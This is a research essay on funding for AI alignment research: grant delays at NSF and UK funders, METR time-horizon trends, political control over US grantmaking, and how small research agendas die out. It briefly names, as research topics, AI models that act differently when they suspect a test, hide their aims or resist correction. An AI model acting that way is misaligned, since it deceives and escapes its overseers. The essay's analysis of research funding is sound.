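The British fund was quicker overall only because applicants had half as long to apply. The planned timetable, published in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, was much faster. It allowed one week to screen short expressions of interest, four weeks for shortlisted teams to write full applications, and three to five weeks for a decision. Applicants would have received decisions between November 5 and 19, about 100 days after the launch.

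The public announcement came three months later, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published for the last day of an international AI summit in India. Ministers may have saved the news for the summit, in which case the winners could have known for weeks. The fund had also grown from £15 million to £27 million since its launch, so some of the time may have gone into bringing in new donors.

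The NSF dates leave out a year of negotiation before the call opened. With that year included, the first awards took about 20 months. The talks began before ChatGPT existed. Researchers who missed the first deadline had to wait for the second, on January 16, 2024. At least two projects that probably came from that round started in October 2024, more than eight months after the deadline.

### How the shutdown and late budgets slowed NSF

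American agencies need money from Congress for each financial year, which starts on October 1. In 2025 Congress had not agreed on a budget by then, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. NSF made no awards for 38 business days, from September 24 to November 18, according to Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal research grants. The longest previous pause since 1970 was 22 business days, during the shutdown of 2018–19. NSF normally pauses for about two weeks around the start of the financial year, so the 2025 shutdown probably added five or six weeks to the pause.

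Awards did not return to normal when the shutdown ended. Jordan Dworkin, who works on innovation policy at Coefficient Giving, explains why in *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?* After Congress appropriates money, an agency has to obligate it, which means committing it to particular grants and contracts. In early 2026 Congress gave NSF $8.8 billion, more than double the administration's request, but NSF was making new awards about 70% more slowly than usual when Dworkin wrote. AAU, an association of leading research universities, gives a similar figure for mid-March in *What is “Slow Spending?”* and blames the White House budget office for releasing funds slowly.

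Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The shutdown cannot explain most of this drop, because it lasted five or six weeks, about a tenth of a year, while awards were around 40% below their level in those four years.

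*美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Nature*, gives two larger causes of the drop in new NSF grants. NSF put $1 billion of its budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use, reportedly in large part for a new programme on areas such as advanced materials and AI. It also began paying most grants in full upfront instead of year by year, so the same budget covers fewer new grants in the short run. Alignment researchers might benefit from the new programme, but only if its definition of AI research includes alignment.

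NSF's decision times lengthened in the 2025 financial year, which ended the day before the shutdown began, so the delays had other causes. Grant Witness records two unusual pauses that year, one at the start of the Trump administration and one during a wave of grant terminations in April. Another followed in June 2026, with no shutdown or budget crisis to explain it.

NSF can carry unspent money into the next year, but a research group has to pay its staff every month. Suppose a federal grant funds eight of a group's ten members, each costs $10,000 a month, and the renewal arrives two months late. The group needs $160,000 from another source to keep them. A group with a private donor can probably ask for a bridging grant, while one that depends entirely on public money may lose people whose funding was about to be renewed.

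### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 69% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 31% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours.

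Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow as follows during the waits in a grant cycle:

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval | 12 days | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| UKRI's target when researchers choose the topic | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
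| NSF's average decision in 2025 | 6.49 months | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Alignment Project, launch to announcement | 205 days | 1.9 | 3.7 times |
| A three-year grant | 36 months | 10 | about 1,000 times |

The table simplifies by applying one rate to every row. Progress was slower in 2023, when NSF ran its first round, and nobody knows whether the current rate will last for three years. If it did, today's best public horizon of about 27 hours would grow to roughly 14 years of full-time human work by the end of a three-year grant, and an applicant cannot sensibly plan experiments for such a system.

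The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10% in either direction, the Alignment Project's 205 days would cover between 1.7 and 2.1 doublings.

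But some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

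The measure describes how long a task takes a person, though people also misread it as how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR chose tasks that a newcomer could do without background knowledge and that a computer could mark. Much alignment research lacks both features, especially where researchers are still working out what would count as success.

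### Which research goes stale?

A time horizon measures what AI can do rather than what people need to know about it, so a funder cannot use it to judge how quickly a research question loses its value. A question about deception might be just as important after the time horizon has doubled ten times, or more so.

Experiments on a specific model probably go out of date fastest. Suppose a team applied to the Alignment Project in September 2025 to study how often GPT-5 behaves differently when it suspects a test. Between the fund's launch and its announcement of awards, METR added 11 models to its list, including GPT-5.2 and, on the day of the announcement, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The team could still run its experiment, but a developer deciding how to train the next model would want to know whether the result applied to the newer ones.

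Tests of AI models can become outdated almost as quickly as the models themselves. METR used its original set of tasks for models released up to November 2025, then moved to a larger set. By May 2026 it was warning that the larger set's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models had become too capable for it. If METR had needed a new public grant for each revision, it would have spent much of that period waiting for a decision.

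A general method stays useful for longer. If a team develops a way to find planted behaviour inside a model, it can try the method on whatever model is current when the money arrives. The method may fail on larger models, as many interpretability methods have, but the team would learn something useful from that. Theory should stay useful longest. A proof about when an ideal agent would resist correction remains valid when companies release new models, so a theorist in agent foundations loses little if a grant is six months late, provided they can cover their living expenses until it arrives.

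Delay can still make theoretical work redundant. If AI systems that can prove theorems solve the problem first, the grant will have paid for work that was no longer needed. Time horizons are more informative about this risk, since they indicate which tasks AI can take over. A proposal that budgets for a programmer to spend a year building a simulator may be out of date before the programmer starts, even if its research question is still worth asking.

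Waiting can also make a question easier to study. A researcher who in 2023 used chess or Go programs to study the oversight of superhuman AI would have had better systems to study two years later.

The length of the grant matters more than the wait for it. If UKRI cut its median decision time from 194.5 to 90 days, a researcher would start about one doubling earlier, but a three-year project spans ten. A researcher can cope with a slow start if the grant lets them change the model, the test and even part of the question halfway through. If they have to deliver exactly what they promised, the result may be obsolete even if the funder decided quickly.

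### Are faster grants better?

Philanthropic funders are sometimes much faster than governments, as Coefficient Giving was with the Tsimerman grant. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund took 161 days from the close of its main 2026 round to its recommendations, almost exactly as long as the two public programmes took from deadline to announcement. Any funder that compares applications in rounds will probably take months. Private funders' speed advantage is largest when a grantmaker already knows the person and can decide without a competition.

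There is more evidence on speed than on quality. Fast Grants, a private scheme for COVID-19 research that opened in April 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours. Most recipients who answered its organisers' survey said their work would not have happened without the money. That suggests the money made a difference, but recipients have a reason to praise a scheme that paid them. The survey also provides no evidence on whether slower reviewers would have chosen better projects. Nobody seems to have compared the results of fast and slow grants for alignment research.

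Medical panels seem able to recognise serious flaws but are poor at ranking sound proposals, so a quick decision need not be much worse than a slow one when proposals are close in quality. Spending extra months ranking borderline proposals probably improves decisions little, and looking for serious flaws is a better use of the time.

Slow review also makes a funder easier to hold to account. NSF sends applicants the reviewers' comments without names, explains why it accepted or rejected the proposal, and screens reviewers for conflicts of interest. A private grantmaker may have excellent reasons for funding a friend, but outsiders usually can't check. Taxpayers can reasonably expect more accountability from a government because they did not choose to pay for the research.

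Speed can be unfair to applicants as well. Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'* describes a call for projects of up to £1.5 million that gave universities three working days and a weekend to submit bids. UKRI had announced in April that the call was coming, but released the full details only on May 28. A former head of strategy at UKRI argued that such calls harm both the quality of bids and equality between applicants. Many alignment groups are small nonprofits, which are much less able to manage a deadline like that than a large university with a professional grants office.

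Whether fewer mistakes are worth a longer wait depends on how quickly the research question loses relevance. In an invented example, a fast review takes one month and picks a useful project 50% of the time, while a slow review takes six months and picks one 60% of the time. A useful project is worth 100 units if it starts immediately, and its value falls steadily the longer it is delayed.

| Time for the project's value to halve | Expected value after fast review | Expected value after slow review |
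|---|---|---|
| 1 year (an experiment on current models) | 47 | 42 |
| 10 years (a problem in theory) | 50 | 58 |

The one-month and six-month reviews are equally good when the value of the research halves every 19 months. With these numbers, a funder should review experiments quickly and theory more slowly. Public funders would then seem well suited to agent foundations, where a late award does the least damage, but their panels are likely to find it the hardest part of alignment to judge. The longer review is only worthwhile if it produces better decisions.

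## Political control over what is funded

Politicians can deliberately change what public money pays for. They can change the wording of a programme or the topics it calls for, stop grants that have already been approved, and change which institutions may receive its money. The Trump administration has done all of these since January 2025, and the British government has changed wording and topics. Most of the documented cases concern subjects other than alignment, so they are better evidence of how political control works than of how much alignment research has lost to it.

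### How "safety" became a word to avoid

In early March 2025, NIST sent an updated agreement to members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, the companies, universities and other organisations that advised the US AI Safety Institute on measurement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove all references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The Trump administration wanted to rid AI of what it called ideological bias. By April, Whitford (2025) was asking in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* how Republican priorities might affect the way NIST studies powerful AI systems.

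In mid-2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On May 29, 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too. According to The National (2026), NIST said that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan.

The work may have changed less than the names. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes six new task groups, which cover AI testing, measurement science, the risks and effects of AI systems, the flaws and biases of generative tools, the cards that document a system, and chemical and biological security.

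One of the consortium's groups covers bias, although NIST had struck out "AI fairness" 14 months earlier. No group is named after alignment, but the consortium's original purpose of supporting "safe and trustworthy AI" never guaranteed any alignment research either. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell what the consortium gave up.

A change of vocabulary can still affect researchers. If officials treat "safety" as a political word, applicants have a reason to leave it out. Someone who tests whether a model hides its aims can call the work "reliability evaluation" and run the same experiment. But a programme officer who reads "reliability" may choose reviewers who specialise in error rates and know little about deception. Students and other funders will also find it harder to tell who works on safety.

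The word "safety" still appears in American grants. In the abstract of *Controlling Generative Models*, an award to Cornell University, NSF writes that the project will "advance the field of artificial intelligence safety". The award number begins with 25, which suggests that NSF received the proposal in the 2025 financial year and so probably approved it under Trump. Researchers who avoid the word may therefore be more cautious than they need to be, at least when applying to NSF.

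### Choosing the topics

Control over which topics are funded is more powerful than control over the words researchers use. A researcher can rename an experiment to suit a call for proposals, but renaming won't help if no call covers the subject.

In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers on those subjects lost a potential funder, while alignment researchers gained one five months later when the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project.

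Something similar happened in the United States. At the time of the British change, Fortune was reporting on planned cuts at the American institute, and many people expected the administration to abandon the subject. In March 2025, the administration removed "AI safety" from a research agreement. But its AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended a programme of alignment-related research on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with NSF and the renamed center at NIST. The same agencies are now running AI Forge on the same three subjects.

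Other fields have done much worse. Researchers sued NSF in November 2026 over its plan to phase out an office that funds 64% of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. Some alignment research could suffer indirectly, because people who study how humans supervise AI systems draw on psychology. But there is no evidence that the office funded alignment research itself.

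So far, political control over topics has mostly helped alignment. This is reassuring about the two governments' intentions, but it also means that alignment's place in their programmes depends on ministers and officials who changed their priorities within a few months.

### Stopping grants that reviewers had approved

In April 2025, NSF began canceling grants it had already awarded. One grant funded a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on why people believe misinformation on social media and how to correct it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that NSF ended the grant on April 18, after paying $513,101 of $881,188. The project had started in 2021 and had ten weeks left.

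NSF had cancelled 1,552 grants by August 29, according to Physics Today. It later reinstated some, but it ended others in May 2026. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) puts the unspent value of grants still terminated in June 2026 at about $762 million.

The researchers who sued claim that agencies chose which grants to end by searching for terms such as "diversity" and "climate change". The government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. A case described in Physics World supports the researchers' account. A scholar at Stony Brook University lost a grant on relations between laboratories and their local communities, then found that the abstract in NSF's database apparently belonged to a different award, which touched on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). If NSF ended the grant because of that abstract, it did so without checking what the project was about.

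FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (October 2026) gives more evidence of who chose which grants to end. It describes messages from April and May 2025 that Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained through freedom of information requests. Many are from or about Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation. Terrell seems to have recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required NSF to run, and to have used a list of grants from the office of Florida's governor. On May 19, Terrell wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

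Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. Democracy Forward and a Democratic member of the committee said the messages contradicted this. The White House replied that Kratsios was speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which he leads, and that DOGE had given agencies one-time guidance on past grants to carry out the president's order on DEI. Kratsios's statement and the messages could both be accurate if he meant only the choice of new proposals, since the messages are about ending old grants. But the messages are good evidence that someone at the White House singled out particular grants. They are weaker evidence of how many grants NSF ended for that reason, because the list is blacked out.

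Cancelling a grant wastes more than rejecting a proposal. A rejected applicant loses the weeks spent on the proposal, while a group that loses its grant in the third year may have to dismiss people in the middle of an experiment. The risk of cancellation also makes public grants less valuable, even those that are never cancelled. If a three-year grant has a 10% chance of being cancelled each year, it has only about a 73% chance of lasting all three. A doctoral student choosing between two laboratories might reasonably prefer the one with private funding, even if it pays less.

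### Holding back money from universities

Officials can also restrict funding to an institution regardless of what its researchers study. On April 9, 2026, NSF's award office put new funding for Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold. Garisto found that the office had stalled 33 proposals from researchers at these universities and their collaborators for an average of 91 days, compared with the usual ten. Many of the delays had started before April 9. Outside reviewers, programme officers and NSF's leaders had already approved all 33 proposals.

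NSF staff told Garisto that such holds are rare and normally used when a university closes or fails an audit. The four universities won 218 new grants between them in 2024, and 13 in the 2026 financial year by late May. NSF was slow with everyone that year, but its award office was handling other universities' research grants at the normal speed. The White House denied taking action against the four universities, and NSF declined to comment. On May 28, NSF removed the note about the hold from its records for Duke, Harvard and Yale. Staff said it had also released a few grants to Harvard and Duke.

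About 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, and several concerned quantum information. Alignment researchers therefore cannot protect themselves from this kind of control by choosing an uncontroversial subject. Princeton and Harvard, for example, each lead a project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. A new alignment proposal from either university could have waited for months in spring 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI.

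In the same month, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, where several alignment researchers work. NSF claimed that the researchers on those grants had not properly disclosed foreign funding, and they replied that they had received none. NSF had already terminated two of the grants once, in 2025. Grant Witness (2026), a group that opposes the cuts, suspects that NSF was targeting the university because its researchers had successfully challenged earlier terminations in court. The suspended grants covered many subjects, which makes it more plausible that the university was the target.

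Decisions about whole institutions are particularly dangerous because they remove the protection of having several grants. If a laboratory has four grants from different public programmes, each with an independent 10% chance of being stopped, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. If a single decision about the university, also with a 10% chance, would stop them all, the chance is 1 in 10. Harvard came close to losing all its grants in 2025, when NSF terminated about 75% of its research grants to the university. A private grant would have helped more than a grant from another federal agency.

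### Did any alignment research lose its grant?

There is no proof that the grants NSF stopped included any for alignment or AI safety. The most likely candidate is *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, which NSF awarded to Harvard in 2023. If NSF had picked which Harvard grants to stop at random, it would have had about a three-in-four chance of stopping this one. Even if NSF did stop it, the reason would have been a dispute with Harvard, not the grant's subject.

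The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that alignment was protected, because NSF had so few alignment grants that we would expect few or no cases even if officials had paid no attention to the subject. NSF used to make more than 10,000 awards a year. If each lasts about three years, it had roughly 30,000 active grants and cancelled about 5% of them by August 2025. If it had chosen grants at random, it would have cancelled about one of the 20 or so projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with about a 36% chance of cancelling none.

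Officials looked for DEI, misinformation and other subjects that the president's supporters dislike. There is no sign that they searched for alignment itself, but some AI safety research overlaps with those subjects. In one summary of their shared project, UCLA and Illinois promise both to align AI with human values and to prevent bias and discrimination. Someone searching for grants on discrimination could easily find the project and might not read far enough to notice the alignment work. Labelling alignment research "trustworthy AI" carries this danger because it ties the research's funding to the politics of fairness and disinformation. In 2023, the broad promises probably made the project more attractive.

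### Giving political appointees the final say

The grant terminations of 2025 were mostly a single campaign, but the administration then tried to make political review a permanent part of grantmaking. In August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requiring each agency to appoint a senior political official to set up a review of new funding calls and grants. These officials must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to others' recommendations. Agencies can still use peer review, but only as advice. The order also requires agencies to rewrite their grant terms to let them end any award that no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest.

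Its effects on a young subfield would be mixed:

| Rule in the order | Likely effect on an immature alignment subfield |
|---|---|
| A senior appointee or a deputy approves every call | One sceptical official could keep a topic out of all of an agency's calls |
| Awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable | Easier for work on AI control, which has a clear link to security, than for agent foundations |
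| Peer review is only advice | An official could rescue a proposal that a panel misunderstood, or block one that it admired |
| Awards include clear benchmarks for success | Suits interpretability better than research that is still looking for a definition of success |
| Agencies fund a broad range of recipients, and some potential long-term breakthroughs as well as immediate results | Could help newcomers and unorthodox agendas |
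| Agencies can end awards for convenience | A group that depends on public money could lose it at any time |

Some of these rules address real complaints about peer review. The medical school experiment found a bias against very novel proposals, which an official who may overrule a panel could in principle correct. Programme managers at DARPA have similar freedom, but DARPA hires them for their technical knowledge and gives them time to learn a subject. A political appointee who reviews every grant at a large agency is unlikely to know much about alignment, and would probably rely on the title, the summary and the name of the university.

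In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) proposed a rule to apply much of this across the government. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reported that the rule would make the review process opaque. OMB received almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and opponents threatened to sue.

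Congress then passed a temporary spending law in September that bars OMB from finalising this rule or anything substantially similar until December 11, 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), from a think tank critical of the administration, describes the block as bipartisan. NSF dropped the parts of its draft guidance that rested only on OMB's proposal, but other agencies are still writing pieces of the rule into their policies, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from an association of biologists. The block does not cancel the executive order behind the rule.

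### What courts and Congress can protect

Courts have reversed some of the decisions. After NSF and other agencies ended grants to the University of California by form letter, six researchers brought a class action in June 2025. Later that month a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore the grants. In May 2026 an appeals court agreed that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the views they seemed to express. On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). In a separate case, a judge ruled in September 2025 that ending Harvard's grants was illegal and permanently banned federal agencies from taking similar action against the university.

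In July 2026, in a lawsuit by 20 states, another judge rejected the government's usual explanation for the terminations, ruling that the administration cannot rely on an OMB regulation to end billions of dollars in grants because they conflict with its priorities (Reuters, *Trump administration cannot cancel grants for disfavored causes, US judge rules*, 2026). *Judge rules OMB can’t retroactively nix grants based on new rules* (Scholtes and Cheney, 2026) explains that the problem was that the government applied goals it had set after making the awards. The ruling protects existing grants, but it may do less for future ones if agencies start to include a clause that lets them end an award for convenience, because the recipient would have accepted that condition from the beginning.

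These victories have other limits. The appeals court in the University of California case sent the researchers' claims under the law that governs how agencies make decisions to a different court. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) adds that the administration could go back to the Supreme Court after a final judgment. In a third case, in August 2026, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay the grants out, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026).

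Even a quick court victory can come too late for a small group. The judge in California acted about nine weeks after the first NSF terminations, which is very fast for a court. The MIT misinformation project, which was not part of that case, was due to end only a week after that. Harvard and the University of California have lawyers and enough money to pay staff while they wait, but an alignment nonprofit with ten employees would probably have neither.

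Courts are most useful when an agency takes away a grant or punishes an institution, because someone has clearly lost something. They can do much less about which words and topics an agency favors. Nobody has a right to a call for proposals on agent foundations, and a judge would be very unlikely to order NSF to publish one. The lawsuit over NSF's social science office may test how far courts will go to protect a field of research.

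Congress has more influence over which subjects are funded because it controls the budget, and in early 2026 it refused the deep cut to NSF that the administration had requested. But new awards still fell that year, which showed how much the administration can decide after Congress has approved the money. Congress could require NSF to spend a given amount on alignment, but Terrell's messages suggest that even programmes required by Congress were not safe from DOGE.

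### Does the word "security" protect alignment research?

Both governments replaced "safety" with "security" or "standards" in 2025, and both have since supported alignment research, so the new words may protect the field. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* gives two reasons for the change: American policymakers increasingly treat technology as a form of national power, and some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a very partisan subject. On this account, alignment researchers benefited when governments separated their work from arguments about bias and speech. For example, a senator who dislikes research on misinformation may still want to know whether an AI system used by the army can be trusted.

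The new word, "security", also suits some alignment research better than "safety" does. The same article explains that people usually talk about safety when something might be inherently faulty, such as an aircraft, and about security when they fear an attack. An AI system that hides its aims is both faulty and, in effect, an attacker. NSF's 2023 safety call excluded research on adversaries, which made it an awkward fit for work on deception. AI Forge asks for research on control, which includes methods for limiting the harm a system could do even if it were working against its overseers. A security programme may be the more natural funder for this part of alignment.

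But other parts of AI safety research fit national security priorities less well. A funder focused mainly on hostile states and terrorists might overlook goal misgeneralisation, which can happen without an attacker. AI companies and defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research challenges for AI Forge, so a subject that none of them expected to use, such as agent foundations, had little chance of being included. An official with problems to solve this year would probably not fund a proof about idealised agents, even if a theorist argued that it would eventually matter for national security.

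Tech Policy Press argues that a national security approach divides countries in ways that affect research agendas as well as regulation. It quotes the American center's aim to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency with that aim might not welcome a finding that leading American models deceive their users, since foreign regulators could cite it. Nobody has shown that the center has suppressed such a finding, but researchers who want another grant might choose a safer question without being told to.

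British experience counts against the stronger versions of this worry. The AI Security Institute's new name did not confine it to cyberattacks and weapons. It leads a fund with international partners, and its advisers include both a theorist who wants provable guarantees and a psychologist. So far, the security label has probably protected more alignment research than it has excluded, particularly in Britain. There is much less evidence from the United States, because AI Forge is new and its awards last only about a year. If those awards go almost entirely to work on attacks by outsiders, the case that the label narrows the field will be much stronger.

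### Should elected governments decide?

There is a serious democratic argument for political control over research funding. Taxpayers have to pay for public research whether or not they agree with it, and they can vote out a president or a legislator but not a review panel. The August 2025 order states that the government holds tax revenue "in trust for the American people". According to E&E News' *Trump blames bureaucrats, NGOs for grant crackdown*, the administration argues that giving the decisions to political appointees will stop "unelected, unaccountable bureaucrats from wasting taxpayer dollars". Experts also have their own interests, and a panel of researchers may well think its field deserves more money.

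Alignment researchers cannot easily reject this argument completely, because their field has gained a lot from political choices. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and British ministers decided to create one too. In 2022 some of the field's supporters ran a coordinated campaign to persuade NSF to choose AI safety as a topic. If one elected government can legitimately start an AI safety programme, the next should usually be able to end it.

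The argument is strongest for broad priorities that a government announces in advance. Voters can judge a decision to spend more on AI and less on social science, and applicants know what the government wants to fund. The argument is weaker for decisions about individual grants, especially secret ones. Voters could not hold the White House responsible for its list of misinformation grants in May 2025, because the public did not learn about the list until 17 months later. Former officials told E&E News that civil servants had traditionally played a large part in awarding grants, partly so that appointees would not appear to favour particular applicants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that, under the proposed OMB rule, an appointee could reject an applicant out of dislike and say that the project did not advance the president's priorities.

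The president and Congress are both elected, so when an official ends grants from a programme that Congress required, one group of elected politicians is overruling another. The governor of Florida has a mandate only from Florida's voters, and that is a poor reason for the governor's office to influence which national research grants survive.

A government could follow all of these principles and still badly damage a subfield that depends on it. Suppose a newly elected government announces a year in advance that it will stop funding alignment research, keeps its promises on existing grants, and treats every university equally. Nobody would have acted improperly, but a group that relied on public grants would have to close unless a private donor took over. Fair procedures would give the group more time to find one.

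## How unorthodox lines of research end

A line of research can end without anyone showing that it was wrong. Usually nobody decides to end it. A few people fail to get funding and turn to something else, no students replace them, and eventually nobody is left who could review a proposal on the subject. Large fields lose people this way every year with little effect, but the same losses may end an agenda with only ten researchers.

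### What researchers do after a rejection

Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Chubin and Hackett, who found that 33% to 48% of natural scientists stopped working on a line of research after funders first rejected it.

Suppose ten people work on an unorthodox problem, their only funder accepts 20% of proposals in each round, and 40% of the people it rejects give up. In the first round, two people are funded and about three of the other eight give up. If the same rates apply in two more rounds and nobody new joins, about three people remain.

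Chubin and Hackett's finding is old, and the percentages do not show how many of these scientists were right to stop. Some probably accepted the reviewers' criticisms, and others may have had a better project to pursue.

Applying again also takes a lot of time. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists in the United States and found that the lead researcher spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal. If a funder accepts 20% of proposals and each attempt is independent, someone who applies once a year has a 51% chance of winning nothing in three years. One respondent applied to NSF four years in a row, was mostly told that money was tight and the proposal had merit, and "finally just gave up".

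The odds are probably worse for people without a recent grant. Fifty respondents had applied in both 2009–11 and 2012 and knew their 2012 result. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the earlier period, 17 won again in 2012, but only one of the other 15 won that year. The sample is small, and stronger researchers presumably win more often. Still, at a success rate of one in 15, the chance of winning nothing in three attempts is about 81%.

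Researchers who win one major grant often fail to win another. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 people who had received their first major grant from the NIH's infectious disease institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win new funding of the same kind.

Space Daily's *For scientists, failure can pay dividends down the road* describes research in which early-career NIH applicants who failed benefited from trying again. But a researcher who later succeeds may do so with a different idea.

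### How an idea disappears while its researchers keep working

Applicants can also give up an idea by reshaping it to fit what funders want. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 scientists and surveyed 82 after critics had attacked their NIH grants as a waste of taxpayers' money. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics.

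In alignment, the pressure may come from an ordinary call for proposals. A theorist who studies how an agent should reason about a world it is part of could respond by proposing to test how well language models predict their own behaviour. That might be good research, but it answers a different question. After two such grants, the theorist's publications and students would all be in the new subject, and returning to the old one would be risky.

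AI may also be making proposals more alike. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), a researcher named Qian discusses why reviewers seem to favour abstracts drafted with AI. One possible reason is that reviewers reward incremental projects likely to yield several publications, and AI helps applicants fit this template. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an unusual proposal may get back a more ordinary one.

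Students make similar compromises before they apply for a grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of private grants, the fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that many doctoral students interested in AI safety ended up in laboratories that worked on something else. He had advised prospective students to give more weight to the quality of a programme than to their freedom to study what they thought important. This is sensible advice for each student, but if they all follow it, a subject with no strong university laboratory gets no new researchers. Gleave also noted that people tend to stay with the research direction they start in.

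Independent researchers often cannot apply for public money. NSF's 2023 call on AI safety, for example, excluded individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund does pay individuals, but Gleave set a high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. Manifund reports that one private fund for individuals and independent researchers is in transition and may pay late. A delay of a few months could easily push someone without a salary into another job.

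### When a grant comes up for renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined what happens to researchers who take risks after winning a grant. They followed 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2015, and compared the 45% that NIH renewed with those that ended. They measured risk in four ways, using each grant's publications, and controlled for the investigator's record, the institution and the review panel.

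| Sign of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited publications | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Later papers cite the new work and ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| The investigator moved away from their own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| The topics differ from those of other researchers funded through the same panel | 4.0 points lower |

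The third row is a warning for anyone who hopes to win a grant with a safe proposal and then move to a bolder idea. Grants also did worse at renewal when the investigator had proposed the change of direction at the start and the panel had approved it. The penalty did not shrink at later renewals, so it compounds. If investigators who stay on course win each renewal 50% of the time and those who move furthest win 43% of the time, about 12% of the first group and 8% of the second would win three in a row.

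The last row is probably closest to an unorthodox agenda's position. It shows the smallest penalty, but everyone in the data had already won a panel's approval once. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore think their figures understate the penalty across all applicants.

Novel grants did better than average at renewal, although the most novel proposals in the medical school experiment scored badly. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its publications combined keywords that had first appeared together within the previous three years. Many such combinations would belong to new subjects that other researchers are also taking up. Agent foundations is unusual in a way that is less likely to help at renewal, because several of its questions are more than a decade old and few reviewers work on them.

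The results are correlations. Some investigators may have chosen not to apply for renewal, although Azoulay and Greenblatt expect that most applied because their laboratories depended on the money.

### How much do extra funders help?

A researcher whom one funder rejects can try another. If each funder accepts a proposal with probability p and decides independently, the chance that at least one of k funders accepts it is:

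1 − (1 − p)^k

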